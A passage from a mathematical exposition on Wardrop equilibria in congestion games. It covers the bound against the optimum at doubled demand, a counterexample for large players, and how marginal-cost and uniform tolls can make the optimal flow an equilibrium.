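Roughgarden and Tardos also proved that, whatever the cost functions, a Wardrop equilibrium never costs more than the optimum for twice the demand. This guarantee is useful because the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost at the same demand can be arbitrarily large when cost functions are steep. One interpretation is that doubling the capacity of every link helps as much as coordinating all the traffic.

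Nguyen proves a slightly more general version, in which the controller routes $1 + r$ times the demand. In the notation used here, let $y$ be the controller's flow. At the Wardrop prices every unit costs at least as much as the equilibrium traffic between the same points, so

$$(1 + r)\,C(w) \le \sum_e y_e\,c_e(w_e).$$

Each term on the right is at most $y_e\,c_e(y_e) + w_e\,c_e(w_e)$, because $y_e c_e(w_e)$ is at most the first summand if $y_e \ge w_e$ and at most the second otherwise. Hence $(1+r)\,C(w) \le C(y) + C(w)$, so the equilibrium costs at most $1/r$ times as much as $y$. Setting $r = 1$ gives the case of doubled demand.

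Cominetti and colleagues show that the extension of this theorem to large players, which relied on the incorrect equilibrium condition, is false. A counterexample uses the earlier network with a shared link and two private links. The shared link is free up to a load of 1 and costs 1 per unit above that. The left pair has negligible travellers with a total demand of 0.9 and a free private link. The right pair has one player with a demand of 0.2 and a private link that costs 2.

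Suppose that all the negligible travellers take the shared link and the player splits its traffic equally between its two links. The shared link has a load of exactly 1 and is free, so the player pays only for its other link, $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. If it moved more traffic to the shared link, it would pay 1 for every unit there, and even moving everything would cost 0.2, so this is an equilibrium. If all the demands are multiplied by 5, the optimum costs nothing, because the player's one unit fits on the shared link for free and the negligible travellers can use their own free link. Shrinking the player further gives the same result for any larger factor.

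A polynomial of high degree can approximate the jump in this cost function. In an example with a shared link that costs $x^{34}$, the equilibrium costs about 0.0899, while a flow that routes twice the demand costs 0.0877. Cominetti and colleagues report that a modified version of the example works with degree 26.

They also use the $\beta$ from their upper bound to prove that the equilibrium never costs more than the optimum for $1 + \beta$ times the demand. This factor is $4/3$ for straight-line costs and about 1.61, 1.87 and 2.13 for polynomials of degree 2, 3 and 4, so doubling the demand is enough for polynomials up to degree 3. Unlike the first bound on the price of anarchy, this guarantee still holds when $\beta$ is greater than 1, although the factor grows with the degree.

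### Tolls for players of different sizes

A toll can make travellers pay for the delay they impose on others. If $x^*$ is the optimal flow, Beckmann and colleagues' toll for negligible travellers on link $e$ is

$$x^*_e\,c_e'(x^*_e).$$

Travellers who pay the marginal-cost toll compare routes by their marginal cost to society, so the optimum becomes an equilibrium. In Pigou's network the toll on link 1 is $1/2$. With half the traffic there, link 1 costs $1/2$ in time and $1/2$ in money, the same total as link 2. The toll does not count towards the social cost, because it is a payment from one party in the system to another.

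A large player already takes account of the delay it causes its own traffic. The toll should charge it only for the delay it causes everyone else, which is

$$(x^*_e - x^*_{i,e})\,c_e'(x^*_e)$$

per unit. This differs between players on the same link, and the largest user pays least. Take Pigou's network with demands of 3/4 for player A and 1/4 for player B, and suppose that they share the optimal load of 1/2 on link 1 in proportion to their demands. A has 3/8 there and should pay a toll of 1/8 per unit, while B has 1/8 and should pay 3/8. Such tolls always make the optimum an equilibrium, but an authority may not be allowed to charge a small company three times as much as a large one for the same road.

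If all $n$ players are equal and have the same endpoints, the problem disappears, because everyone then pays $(1 - 1/n)\,x^*_e\,c_e'(x^*_e)$. For unequal players, Cominetti and colleagues tried to at least improve the equilibrium with a uniform toll, set at a fixed fraction of the toll for negligible travellers. The fraction is $1/2$ for costs of degree 1 and 2, and $1/b$ for higher degrees $b$. This lowers their upper bound from $3/2$ to $4/3$ for straight-line costs, from 2.56 to 2 for degree 2, and from 7.83 to 4.53 for degree 3.

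Uniform tolls can achieve the optimum exactly. Swamy proved that such tolls always exist in *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games*, as did Yang and Zhang in a 2008 paper on networks with several kinds of user. Both proofs use a method that Lisa Fleischer, Kamal Jain and Mohammad Mahdian had developed for individually negligible travellers who value time differently. The tolls can also be computed efficiently.

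The optimum fixes the total load on each link but not how the players share it. Once the total loads are known, as noted earlier, each player's equilibrium split minimises a convex function of its own loads $y_{i,e}$. Suitable tolls come from minimising the sum of these functions over all players, subject to their demands and to the limit $\sum_i y_{i,e} \le x^*_e$ on every link. This problem is convex, so each link has a toll $\tau_e \ge 0$ at which the players would respect the limit voluntarily. The toll is the same for every player because the limit applies to the total load. With these tolls, each player's part of the solution equalises $c_e(x^*_e) + y_{i,e}\,c_e'(x^*_e) + \tau_e$ over the routes it uses, which is the equilibrium condition in the game with tolls. When costs are strictly increasing, the solution also fills every link to its limit, since otherwise it would route the same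 demands at a lower total cost than the optimum.

In the example, the solution has A and B each send 1/4 on link 1, where the toll is 1/4. Each player's marginal cost on link 1 is then $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1$. B sends all its traffic on link 1, and A sends its remaining 1/2 on link 2. The uniform toll works because it changes who uses the fast link. A has a smaller share of that link than if the players divided the load in proportion to their size, so A needs the same toll as B.

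These proofs show that the optimum is an equilibrium of the game with tolls, but if that game has several equilibria, the players might settle at another. A fixed toll adds a constant to a link's cost function, which leaves its slope and curvature unchanged. Harks's two conditions for uniqueness therefore hold with tolls whenever they hold without them, and in those games the optimum is the only equilibrium with tolls.
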